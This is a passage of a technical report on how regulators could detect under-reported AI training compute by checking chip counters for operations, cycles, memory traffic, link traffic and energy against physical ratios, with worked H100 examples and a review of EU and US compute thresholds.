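# Cross-checking several chip counters against physical ratios to detect falsified compute reports

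## What AI chips count, and how compute reports could be false

Developers train large artificial intelligence (AI) models on accelerators, chips that do many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. An arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Several governments now impose legal duties based on training compute, which developers report themselves. Accelerators may offer a way to check these reports, because a chip must use clock cycles, move data and draw electricity to do arithmetic, and it records all three.

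A compute report states how many operations a set of chips performed over a period. The operator, who runs the chips, submits it, and the verifier checks it. If the operator understates the operations but leaves the other readings unchanged, the figures may be inconsistent.

### Why developers report training compute

Legislators wanted to identify the most capable models before anyone had tested them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can estimate training compute in advance and that outsiders could in principle verify it. They add that compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold mainly affects rich companies. They concede that the link between training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on later stages of training and on computation when a model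 is used.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Davis Polk, another law firm, says both states keep their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

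The EU amended its AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the amendment to missing technical standards and delays in national governance, and reports that it postponed deadlines for high-risk systems. Article 51, which classifies general-purpose models, remains in the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The stated reasons for the amendment do not concern the 10^25 figure, but the studies that give this figure predate the amendment.

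Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August, with extra questions for those with models in the systemic-risk class.

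The compute figure itself is an estimate. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) lets providers use any method, so long as the result is accurate to within 30% in their own "best judgement". One method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the seconds of use, H the chip's peak speed and U the share of that peak the chips achieved. The guidelines give the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100 accelerators. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or about two weeks on a cluster of 16,384 H100s (the size Meta used for its Llama 3.1 405B model). The second method needs no hardware data. It multiplies the number of model parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text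 the model learns from), and then by six.

A 30% margin is wide when a duty depends on a single threshold. A provider could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and stay within the margin even if it had really used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches to governing AI compute and found that all of them rely on self-reported compute figures, with no technical means of testing them. California's SB 53 was going to require independent audits from 2030, but its drafters dropped the requirement to meet opponents' objections (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

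The legal figure and the chips' own total also differ by design. The European Commission tells providers to include the operations that generated private synthetic data, even for discarded samples, but lets them leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory. The chips' counters don't distinguish between included and excluded work. An honest provider's legal figure will therefore usually be lower than an honest count of everything the chips did, and someone has to account for the difference.

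### Five quantities and the counters nearest to them

Five quantities matter for a physical check: operations, active cycles (clock ticks during which the matrix units were executing instructions), bytes to and from the chip's main memory, bytes over the links to other chips, and energy. A counter is a circuit or firmware register that tallies one of them. NVIDIA, for example, provides two pieces of software for reading the counters on its accelerators. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) lets a program query the state of a chip, and Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) gathers readings from many chips at once.

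| Quantity | Where it arises | Nearest existing reading |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Matrix units and the smaller arithmetic units beside them | No running total in NVML or DCGM; developers' profiling tools count the instructions of individual programs |
| Active cycles | The clock that drives the matrix units | DCGM's share of cycles in which the matrix units were busy, together with the clock speed from NVML |
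| Memory bytes | Controllers between the processor and its memory stacks | DCGM's share of cycles in which the memory interface was moving data |
| Interconnect bytes | Ports for NVLink (chip to chip) and PCIe (chip to host computer) | DCGM's rates of bytes sent and received |
| Energy | Sensors in the power circuits of the board | NVML's running total in millijoules, and the current draw in milliwatts |

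The first row matters because the law is concerned with operations. Ansari, drawing on an analysis by the research organisation RAND, lists FLOP among the quantities that the H100's internal counters already track, along with instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. However, everyday monitoring tools do not report the FLOP total. An operator who relies on them has to convert the busy share of the matrix units into active cycles, then multiply by the number of operations the chip performs per cycle.

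That last factor depends on the number format. Erben and colleagues put the gain from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic at roughly two-fold, and the European guidelines count an operation in either format as one operation. The same number of active cycles can therefore correspond to one operation total or to roughly twice that total. If the operator calculated the operations from the active cycles, the two numbers will always agree, so comparing them tests nothing. The comparison is a real check only if the chip counts operations separately.

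Memory readings need a similar conversion, from the share of time the memory was busy to bytes, using its peak bandwidth. Link traffic is already counted in bytes. Firmware calculates energy by adding up the products of sampled current and voltage, since no circuit counts joules directly. The total also includes energy used by the memory and supporting circuits, and the chip's idle draw, so only part of it went into arithmetic.

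### From the circuit to the verifier

The read path is the chain of hardware, firmware and software that a reading passes through before the verifier sees it. For an energy reading, sensors on the board take samples, and firmware on a small processor inside the chip converts them to watts and keeps a running total of energy. The driver, which is software on the host computer, fetches that total and passes it to NVML. A monitoring program such as DCGM reads it at intervals, perhaps every second, and writes it to a database. The operator then summarizes the database in a compute report.

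A counter can reset with no ill intent. NVML's energy total restarts from zero when someone reloads the driver, which is routine maintenance. A verifier who sees only a month's first and last values would miss the energy the chip used before the reload.

A reading gets easier to alter as it moves from the chip's sensors to the operator's database. Changing what the sensors measure takes physical work on the board, and changing the firmware means getting past the manufacturer's signature check. From the driver onwards, the host computer's administrator controls every program that handles the reading, which ends up as an entry in the operator's own database. An operator can also pass off an old reading as a fresh one, because the value that NVML returns is unsigned and carries no proof of which chip produced it or when. Reusing existing counters is the cheapest of three metering designs, but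 Ansari judges it the weakest against a hostile operator, because firmware interfaces expose the counters and NVIDIA meant them for debugging.

Logging every chip also produces a lot of data. Five readings a second from each of 100,000 chips over 90 days come to almost four trillion values. Erben and colleagues note that hardware in clusters of this size fails about every 30 minutes, and they suggest that regulators accept averages in place of logs for each chip. Averages are sensible for honest reporting, but they make a dishonest report harder to catch, because a mismatch confined to a tenth of the chips shrinks tenfold in the average for the whole cluster.

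### Three ways a report can be wrong

Honest error is the most ordinary way for a compute report to be false. NVML's "GPU utilisation" reading is the share of time during which any program was running on the chip, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data can show 100%. Language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed, according to Erben and colleagues, so a provider who used the NVML reading as U in the formula could overstate its compute by up to a factor of five. The same study reports that hardware-based and design-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when the estimator has to guess some of the inputs.

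A report can also be false because someone altered the record of what the chips did somewhere along the read path. Physical ratios apply most directly to this case, since anyone who changes one quantity has to change the others to match.

In the third case, the operator submits accurate readings but gives a false account of what ran. It might describe training as evaluation or as serving customers, or submit readings from only some of its chips. Comparing the counters won't expose this, because they agree with each other. The verifier instead needs a way to recognise the kind of work the chips did. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to mislead the verifier.

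For compute thresholds, under-reporting is the main concern because it lets an operator escape duties, while over-reporting only adds duties it could have avoided. How much an operator would have to leave out depends on the size of the run. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a report would have to omit nearly three quarters of that to fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, undeclared work (operations that the chips executed but the report omits) of one sixth would be enough. That is well within the 30% that the European guidelines allow for honest mistakes, so near the threshold a deliberate omission can be as small as an ordinary estimation error.

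### Who controls what

The records an operator controls depend on who the operator is. A cloud customer, meaning a developer that rents its chips, chooses the programs and often administers the operating system and driver, but does not control the building's electricity meters or the landlord's billing records. The data-centre owner controls those and has physical access to the boards. When the two are separate companies, the owner can provide a second source of evidence, since cloud firms already record chip-hours, hardware configuration, power draw and network use for their own purposes. Erben and colleagues describe how regulators could compare such records with a provider's declaration. They caution that the records give only an upper bound on the size of a training run, and that about 75% of data centres lie outside Europe. They also see less value in the comparison when the developer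 and cloud firm belong to the same group, in which case one company holds every record.

A state can also be an operator or back one. It can give orders to both the customer and the owner, and it has the means to attack the chips physically, so a check that is enough against a company may do little against a government. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want outsiders to be able to check claims about the use of large-scale computing, and think the mechanisms may need to withstand state attackers.

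Erben and colleagues describe several options for enforcing the AI Act without endorsing any one of them. One is a simple version of cross-checking, in which the regulator would compare the hardware-based estimate, the design-based estimate and perhaps a third inferred from energy consumption, and would treat a gap of more than ten-fold as evidence of non-compliance. They think that each additional estimate makes under-reporting harder, but say that the method would not detect fraud, because the provider supplies all the inputs and the regulator has no access to the hardware.

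It is not yet known whether readings from the chips themselves would do better. A verifier could collect several of the five quantities and check whether their ratios are physically plausible. It is unclear whether this check would detect a report that omits some of the computing, or how large the omission would have to be. No published experiment appears to have tried this with all five quantities on deliberately falsified reports, so for now any answer has to rely on tests of the separate parts.

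## Physical relations between operations, cycles, bytes and energy

An operator who understates the number of operations still has to report cycles, bytes and joules. A verifier can detect the understatement if those readings imply a higher operation count than the one reported. Several of the best-known relations in chip engineering set only a maximum on the number of operations, so they can't be used to detect a count that is too low.

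As in the European Commission's formula, let C be the number of operations, L the seconds of use and H the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s. All quantities are for one chip.

### Operations and active cycles

The matrix units do a fixed number of operations in every active cycle:

C = A × k

Here A is the number of active cycles and k is the number of operations per active cycle, in FLOP per cycle, which depends on the chip's design. The H100 has 132 processing blocks. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA engineers, reports that the matrix units in each block do 4,096 FLOP per cycle on 16-bit numbers (FP16). The whole chip therefore does 540,672 FLOP per cycle. At the matrix units' maximum clock speed of 1,830 MHz, this gives the published peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s).

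Converting DCGM's busy share into A requires the actual clock speed, because a busy chip slows down to stay within its power and heat limits. During one long matrix multiplication on an H100, Pedersen and colleagues recorded clock speeds between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz, with a mean of 1,352 MHz. Assuming 1,830 MHz throughout would have overstated the operations by 35%. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for these readings, includes a similar example from an A100, the H100's predecessor. The matrix units were active in about 93% of cycles, but the chip ran at about 253 TFLOP/s, or 81% of its peak. A clock running 13% below its maximum would explain the gap, although the sample output doesn't include the clock speed.

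This relation can be used to detect an operator who lowers the operation count but leaves the cycle readings alone. It is the tightest relation because k is an engineering constant, the number of operations the hardware performs in each active cycle. The chip executes slightly more operations than the mathematics requires, since software pads the edges of matrices with zeros to fill fixed-size tiles. In controlled tests, Pedersen and colleagues found that the cycle-based estimate of utilisation was within one to three percentage points of the true figure.

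The two-fold uncertainty between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers (FP8) applies here too. On an H100, k also halves between 16-bit numbers and TF32, a trimmed 32-bit format. Without evidence of the format, the number of operations inferred from a cycle reading therefore has a four-fold range.

A smaller gap arises because the reading leaves out work done by arithmetic units other than the matrix units. Pedersen and colleagues cite 99.8% as the share of a transformer layer's operations that are matrix multiplication, so the reading misses almost none of the operations in an honest training run. The other units can do at most 256 FLOP per block per cycle on 32-bit numbers, or about 67 TFLOP/s for the chip. A hostile operator could therefore use them to hide work equal to as much as 7% of the chip's 16-bit peak.

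### The roofline is two separate ceilings

A chip's arithmetic units stand idle when data doesn't arrive fast enough. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, described this limit with a simple model that chip engineers still use. It depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte moved to or from main memory:

I = C / Q

Q is the number of bytes, so I is in FLOP per byte. Williams and colleagues call it operational intensity, to make clear that they count only the traffic that reaches main memory after the on-chip caches have absorbed the rest. A program can't run faster than the chip's peak. Nor can it run faster than the memory can supply data, which is the bandwidth B (in bytes per second) times the operations done on each byte:

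C / L ≤ min(H, I × B)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit slopes upwards and then goes flat. The bend, or ridge point, is at H / B. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), which puts its ridge point at about 295 FLOP per byte. Memory bandwidth limits speed below that intensity, and arithmetic limits it above.

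The roofline contains operations, bytes and time, so it looks like a good test of one against the others. However, a speed below the minimum of two limits has to be below both of them. Written separately, with C / Q in place of I, the two conditions are:

C / L ≤ H

C / L ≤ (C / Q) × B

In the condition with B, the operation count is on both sides and cancels. Rearranging gives a compute ceiling and a memory ceiling:

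C ≤ H × L (in FLOP)

Q ≤ B × L (in bytes)

Lowering the reported operation count C moves a report further below the compute ceiling and doesn't change its position relative to the memory ceiling, which limits only bytes per second. Understating C therefore never puts a report above the roofline. Halving C halves both the reported speed and the reported intensity, so on the usual logarithmic axes the point moves down and to the left, parallel to the sloped part of the roof, and can't cross it.

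The lower speed wouldn't look odd either, because a chip reported at 20% of its peak could be running ordinary software. Patel and Singh report that a well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90% of an H100's peak, but that an optimised version of attention, the step in which a language model relates words to each other, reaches only about 35%.

The roofline does expose a report with too many operations for the declared chips and time. This can help when the verifier knows the operation count, for instance from a model's published size and training data, and the operator has understated the chip-hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would need 10.7 million H100-hours even at peak speed throughout, so any declaration of fewer H100-hours would be false.

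The memory ceiling exposes any invented byte total larger than the memory could have carried. NVIDIA says that in practice the memory interface is active in at most about 80% of cycles, so a verifier could reasonably lower this ceiling by a fifth. Links to other chips have a similar ceiling, set by link bandwidth. The H100's NVLink ports carry up to 900 GB/s in both directions combined.

### The least traffic a matrix multiplication needs

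Memory traffic has a minimum as well as a maximum, because a chip's caches can hold only a small part of a large matrix at once. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, derived this minimum by modelling a computation as a game with red and blue pebbles. A red pebble marks a value held in fast memory, which has room for S values, and a blue pebble marks one held in slow memory. The traffic is the number of moves that copy a value between the two memories.

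Their proof for matrix multiplication divides the computation into stretches, each containing S transfers. During one stretch the processor can use at most the S values it already had and the S values that arrived, and from 2S values it can form only on the order of S × √S of the products it needs. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix (with k here a matrix dimension) takes m × k × n products, so the number of stretches is at least on the order of mkn / (S√S). Each stretch contains S transfers, which makes the minimum traffic:

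Q ≥ constant × mkn / √S (in values)

A standard way of arranging the work shows what the constant is. Keep a square block of the result in fast memory, √S values on each side. Each step brings in one column of √S values from one matrix and one row of √S values from the other, and uses them for S multiply-add pairs. That is 2√S values moved for 2S FLOP. With two bytes per value, the traffic is

Q ≈ 2 × C / √S (in bytes, at 16 bits)

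Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019) proved tight versions of the bound for one processor and for many, and found a schedule that comes within 0.03% of the optimum with 10 MB of fast memory. The H100 has a 50 MB shared cache, enough for 25 million 16-bit values. The square root of 25 million is 5,000, so the chip has to move at least about one byte for every 2,500 FLOP. Counting the chip's smaller caches and registers as fast memory would lower this minimum somewhat. The bound covers only the ordinary method of multiplying matrices, and some other methods need fewer multiplications.

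The minimum exposes an operator who reports operations truthfully but reports fewer memory bytes than those operations require. It misses one who reports the bytes truthfully but underreports the operations, because the required traffic falls in proportion to the reported operations. The minimum is weaker still for links. A chip working alone on a small job needs no link traffic, so the verifier can expect a minimum only after establishing that the operator spread one job over many chips.

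### Energy per operation

Each time a circuit on the chip switches, it uses a small amount of energy, and an operation takes a certain amount of switching. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from this to relate power to speed:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F the operation rate in FLOP/s, r the energy per operation in joules, and P₀ the overhead, meaning the power the chip draws for everything except computing. One picojoule (pJ) is 10^-12 joules, so a chip running at 1 TFLOP/s and using 1 pJ per operation draws 1 W for its arithmetic. Over the whole period, the energy E is

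E = r × C + P₀ × L

Clock speed doesn't directly affect r. A faster clock makes the circuits switch more often without changing the energy per switch, but chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, and the energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage. According to Kimpson and colleagues, r also depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and how far the data travels. On an A100, they measured between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ for a 16-bit operation.

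Because r varies, the verifier can only ask whether an honest run could have used this much energy. If r_max is the highest plausible energy per operation and E₀,max the highest plausible overhead energy, the report passes when

E ≤ r_max × C + E₀,max

The test has only an upper limit because undeclared work can only add energy. It exposes an operator who understates the operations but leaves the energy reading unchanged. If the energy looks too low for the reported operations, the operator has either overstated the operations or lowered the energy reading. A separate test using the lowest plausible r would expose either change.

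Cycles and energy use rise and fall together on working machines. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, compared four weeks of readings from 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University. Power had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of processing blocks in use, but only 0.79 with the standard utilisation figure from NVIDIA's command-line tool. The jobs were ordinary ones and the measure covered the processing blocks as a whole, so the result supports a link between activity and power but gives little information about the energy of a single matrix operation.

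### What a low report has to violate

An honest operation can use only so many active cycles, so many bytes and so many joules, and a verifier needs these maximums to expose under-reporting. Take any one of these resources and call the total used X. Suppose the run really used x of it per operation, and that no honest run uses more than x_max. The true total is then X = x × C. A reported count C_rep passes if

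X ≤ x_max × C_rep

Substituting x × C for X gives C_rep ≥ (x / x_max) × C. The largest share of the operations that can go missing without failing the check is therefore

1 − x / x_max

If the run already used as much of a resource, such as energy, per operation as an honest run can, the operator can't leave any operations out of the report. If honest runs can use twice as much per operation as this run did, the operator can leave out up to half the operations. A verifier who applies several such limits to readings the operator hasn't altered can use the one that allows the fewest omissions.

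Physics mostly sets minimums on the seconds, bytes and joules that a given amount of arithmetic takes, and each minimum implies a maximum on C. Physics sets no maximum on bytes or joules per operation, since a program could copy data without ever multiplying anything. For bytes and joules, x_max therefore has to come from observations of honest runs. Active cycles are the exception, because a verifier who knows the format can get the operations per active cycle from the hardware design.

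### An example chip-day

Take an H100 that runs at 40% of its peak of 989 TFLOP/s for 24 hours, doing all its arithmetic at FP16. It executes

0.40 × 989 × 10^12 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP

For the other readings, suppose that the chip draws 600 W on average, including 100 W of overhead, that its memory interface moves data 30% of the time, and that its links carry 100 GB/s. These values are illustrative, not measured.

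In one day the matrix units are then active for 6.3 × 10^13 cycles. That is 40% of all cycles at the maximum clock speed, and it would be 54% at the 1,352 MHz average from the NVIDIA test. The memory moves 87 petabytes (PB, or 10^15 bytes) and the links carry 8.6 PB. The chip uses 51.8 megajoules (MJ), or 14.4 kWh. Overhead takes 8.6 MJ of this, which leaves 43.2 MJ for computing, or 1.26 pJ per FLOP.

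Now suppose the operator reports half the operations and leaves every other reading as it was.

| Check | Limit for the day | Accurate report | Half the operations missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations within peak speed | At most 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^19, passes | 1.7 × 10^19, passes |
| Memory bytes within bandwidth | At most 289 PB | 87 PB, passes | 87 PB, passes |
| Link bytes within bandwidth | At most 78 PB | 8.6 PB, passes | 8.6 PB, passes |
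| Memory bytes above the matrix minimum | At least one byte per 2,500 FLOP | 87 PB against 14 PB, passes | 87 PB against 7 PB, passes |
| Energy within the 700 W power limit | At most 60 MJ | 52 MJ, passes | 52 MJ, passes |
| Operations per active cycle | 540,672 at FP16 | 540,672, passes | 270,336, fails |
| Energy per operation, less overhead | At most 2.19 pJ | 1.26 pJ, passes | 2.53 pJ, fails |

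The false report passes all five physical limits. On a roofline chart, its intensity drops from 394 to 197 FLOP per byte, and the roof at that point drops to 660 TFLOP/s, still far above the reported speed of 198 TFLOP/s.

A report that gives half the true operations per cycle for an FP16 run fails the cycle check only if the verifier knows that the chip ran at FP16, because an honest TF32 run would produce the same ratio.

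The limit on energy per operation comes from A100 measurements and only illustrates the arithmetic. An H100 needs less power for each unit of peak speed, so its true limit may well differ. With 2.19 pJ as x_max and 1.26 pJ as x, up to 42% of the operations could be missing without failing the check. If the verifier has to allow for TF32, this limit also rises, because Kimpson and colleagues found that TF32 operations use more energy than 16-bit ones. Uncertainty about the format therefore loosens both the cycle check and the energy check.

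At 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP per chip-day, 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 179 days on 16,384 chips or 29 days on 100,000. The chips alone use about 42 GWh of electricity. A 10% error on a run that size is 10^25 FLOP, equal to the European threshold.

### How the workload changes the ratios

Developers increasingly mix number formats within a single run. Pedersen and colleagues handle this by calculating an effective peak speed from the operations Cᵢ in each format and the peak Hᵢ for that format:

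H_eff = ΣCᵢ / Σ(Cᵢ / Hᵢ)

If an H100 does half its operations in FP8 and half in FP16, its effective peak is 1,319 TFLOP/s. Calculating this peak requires knowing the split. Wassermann and colleagues describe readings, available since the H100's generation, that divide matrix activity into integer, half-precision and double-precision shares but don't list FP8 separately. Blackwell, the next generation, adds a 4-bit format with a theoretical speed four times that of 16-bit arithmetic, which further widens the range of possible effective peaks.

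Memory traffic per operation varies far more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of attention over 4,096 tokens. A standard program writes large intermediate results to main memory and reads them back, so it performs about 62 FLOP per byte of traffic. An ideal version keeps those results on the chip and performs the same operations with 33 times less traffic, or 2,048 FLOP per byte.

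Serving a model can have a much lower intensity than that. When a model writes one token at a time for one user, the chip uses each weight it loads only once. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte. The H100's memory would then limit it to around 3.4 TFLOP/s, about 0.3% of its peak. *Compression Trinity* (2026) places the main training phase under the flat part of the roof and this kind of serving under the slope.

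Honest work can use anything from one byte per FLOP to one byte per 2,000 FLOP, and a limit that allowed for this whole range would be useless. The verifier has to know roughly what kind of work the chip was doing to use the byte ratio to check the operation count.

Energy per operation also varies between programs, because moving data takes energy. Patel and Singh quote 1,300–2,600 pJ for fetching eight bytes from off-chip memory, against a few pJ for an operation on the chip. Their figures are for an old manufacturing process and conventional memory, and the stacked memory on an H100 uses less. A program that fetches a byte for every operation would still use far more energy on moving data than on arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues measured a program limited by arithmetic, and they expect the location of the data to matter much more for one limited by memory. A limit on energy per operation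 high enough to allow for serving is therefore probably far too loose for training.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, complicate both the chip readings and the estimate based on model size. The chips have to keep every sub-network in memory and send tokens to one another, so Patel and Singh expect more memory pressure and more communication between chips. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. Putting the full parameter count into the Commission's second formula would give 3.6 times too many operations, so unfalsified chip readings would look as if most of the work were missing.

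### How the chip design changes the ratios

The ridge point and the energy per operation differ between chips. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a paper on simulating language models on GPUs, notes that memory can limit an operation on one chip while arithmetic limits the same operation on another. Patel and Singh list the specifications of many accelerators. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives the ridge point, and dividing its power limit by the peak rate gives a rough idea of how energy per operation has changed.

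| Chip | Peak at 16 bits (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) | Power limit ÷ peak (pJ per FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | 1.28 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 0.71 |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 8 | 281 | 0.44 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 7.37 | 313 | about 0.26 |
| AWS Trainium2 | 667 | 2.9 | 230 | about 0.75 |
| Groq LPU | 188 | 80, on the chip | 2.4 | Power not published |
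| Cerebras WSE-3 | 125,000, sparse | 21,000, on the chip | 6 | Power not published |

The last column shows how quickly a limit goes out of date, though it is not a measured energy per operation, since chips rarely sustain their peak. By these figures, the B200 needs about a third of the A100's energy per FLOP, so a limit carried over from the A100 would allow a great deal of undeclared work on a B200.

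Groq and Cerebras build chips without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies most other AI accelerators. A Groq chip keeps its data in about 230 MB of on-chip memory, so it has no off-chip memory traffic to measure. Serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes around 576 of these chips, and a ratio check would have to use the traffic between them instead. Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory on it. Training a model on one wafer needs no traffic between chips, so a check there would have no link reading to use. The relation between operations and cycles is also hard to apply from public information, because Cerebras has published its peak speed only for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips zeros, and not for ordinary matrices.

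## The case for comparing several counters

A chip's counters all rise with the work it does, so an honest operator's figures agree without extra work. An operator who lowers one figure has to work out what the others would have shown on a smaller run and change those too. For five monthly totals, that takes a few minutes of arithmetic. The case for comparing counters depends on making falsification much more work, by checking more quantities over shorter periods on every chip, and is stronger if the operator can't alter some of the readings.

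### What each extra relation adds

In the example of an H100 running for a day, a report that halved both the operations and the cycles would pass the cycle check but fail the energy check. Adding a check never makes it easier for a false report to pass, but it doesn't help if honest work varies so much that the new limit excludes nothing the old ones allowed. Five quantities give ten pairs to compare, but only four of the ratios are independent, and the other six can be calculated from them.

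The clearest demonstration comes from an ordinary processor. Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPoint*, studied the part of an Intel chip that translates a program's memory addresses into physical ones. When the chip has no translation stored, it looks one up in a table, which engineers call a walk. One counter records missing translations, another the walks started and another the walks completed. If every missing translation needs its own completed walk, then

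missing translations ≤ walks completed ≤ walks started

Lindsay and colleagues give an example of readings that break this rule. Without the counter for completed walks, the verifier can only compare missing translations with walks started, and the same readings pass. Replacing the completed-walk counter with another from the same part of the chip doesn't help, so the choice of counters matters as well as the number. They also found that the number of relations grows faster than the number of counters.

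Their software finds the relations automatically, by listing every path an instruction can take through the chip:

v = Σ S(p) × f(p), with every f(p) ≥ 0

Here S(p) is how much each counter rises along path p, f(p) is the number of instructions that took that path, and v is the final set of readings. Readings are possible only if some set of non-negative f(p) produces them. A verifier could treat each kind of work on an AI chip as a path, with a matrix multiplication or a memory copy adding its typical amounts of cycles, bytes and joules. The method cannot detect a report that scales every reading down by the same factor, because the scaled readings are also possible.

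It also has practical problems. The processor can count only four to eight events at once, so software rotates through a longer list and estimates the totals. With 19 counters in use, the readings were too noisy to tell with 99% confidence whether they broke one representative relation. Lindsay and colleagues reduced this problem by using correlations between counters.

Genuine readings can break a relation that experts take for granted, which is a more awkward problem for a verifier. Researchers had assumed that misses in one cache could never outnumber walks, but on this chip the misses did, probably because the chip merges some walks and abandons others. Lindsay and colleagues were trying to learn how the chip works, so they treated each violation as a mistake in their own model. A verifier would have to rule out such a mistake before accusing an operator.

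*Wave* (Xu, Gong et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to NVIDIA chips. It checks a claim about a language model's size against the counter readings that a model of that size should produce. The accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave*, searches for a smaller model that could explain the same readings. It tests claims 25% below and 25% above the true size on three chips, including the H100. This is close to a ratio check, but the claim is about the model's size and the counter readings are genuine.

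### Many chips and many hours

A verifier can repeat the same checks on every chip every hour, which makes 393,216 checks a day on a cluster of 16,384 chips. If each reading were off by a random 5%, the average over a day would be off by less than 0.01%. Averaging reduces only random errors, so if every sensor of one type reads 5% low, the average will also be 5% low.

Repeating a check also produces more false alarms. If 1% of honest readings failed, the same cluster would produce about 3,900 failures a day. O'Gara and colleagues raise this problem for tamper sensors, where even a rare false alert would disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. A verifier would have to look for patterns in the failures, such as a group of chips that fails the check every night.

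Chips that work on one job can also serve as references for each other. In synchronous training, each chip processes its share of the data, exchanges results with the others and waits for the slowest before starting the next step. Chips with the same role should therefore show similar cycles, bytes and joules per step. If one chip reports 20% fewer operations than its neighbours but the same energy, it stands out, even if the verifier doesn't know the normal energy per operation for that model of chip. Comparing chips this way avoids relying on limits that go out of date as chips improve, but it doesn't help if the operator has altered every chip's figures in the same way.

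Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this shared rhythm in simulated power readings for a whole data centre. With a meter sampling at least twice a second and a false-alarm rate of 1%, their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. Only one of the eight hiding strategies they tried defeated the method over five minutes, concealing training in up to 73% of observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. The results support the idea that chips in one job share a rhythm, and they show the value of repeated checks, but they come from simulated power, not real counters.

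Across a closed group of chips, the total bytes sent over the links between them should nearly equal the total received. If an operator leaves some chips out of the report, the remaining chips' counters may include traffic to and from the missing ones. O'Gara and colleagues warn about this kind of selective reporting and argue that a verifier needs to know which devices belonged to a cluster before relying on its totals. The verifier would also have to separate traffic between chips from traffic to host computers and storage.

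The same idea can also apply to a whole site, by comparing the chips' use with their total capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes adding up all declared and verified uses of the chips and checking that too little capacity remains for a prohibited training run. It notes that honest figures may also fail to match, because recomputing values to save memory can make the chips do 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run declared as 10^25.

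### A test that the operator can know

Ratio checks depend less on secrecy than some other tests, because the relations between counters come from hardware design and physics. An operator who knows all of these relations still has to produce readings that satisfy them. Being able to disclose the test matters most between rival states, since neither is likely to accept an accusation based on a test it couldn't inspect.

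Publishing the test would also mean publishing the limits on bytes and joules per operation, which an operator could use to calculate how many operations it could omit. The limits therefore have to be tight enough to keep that number small.

### Secure meters

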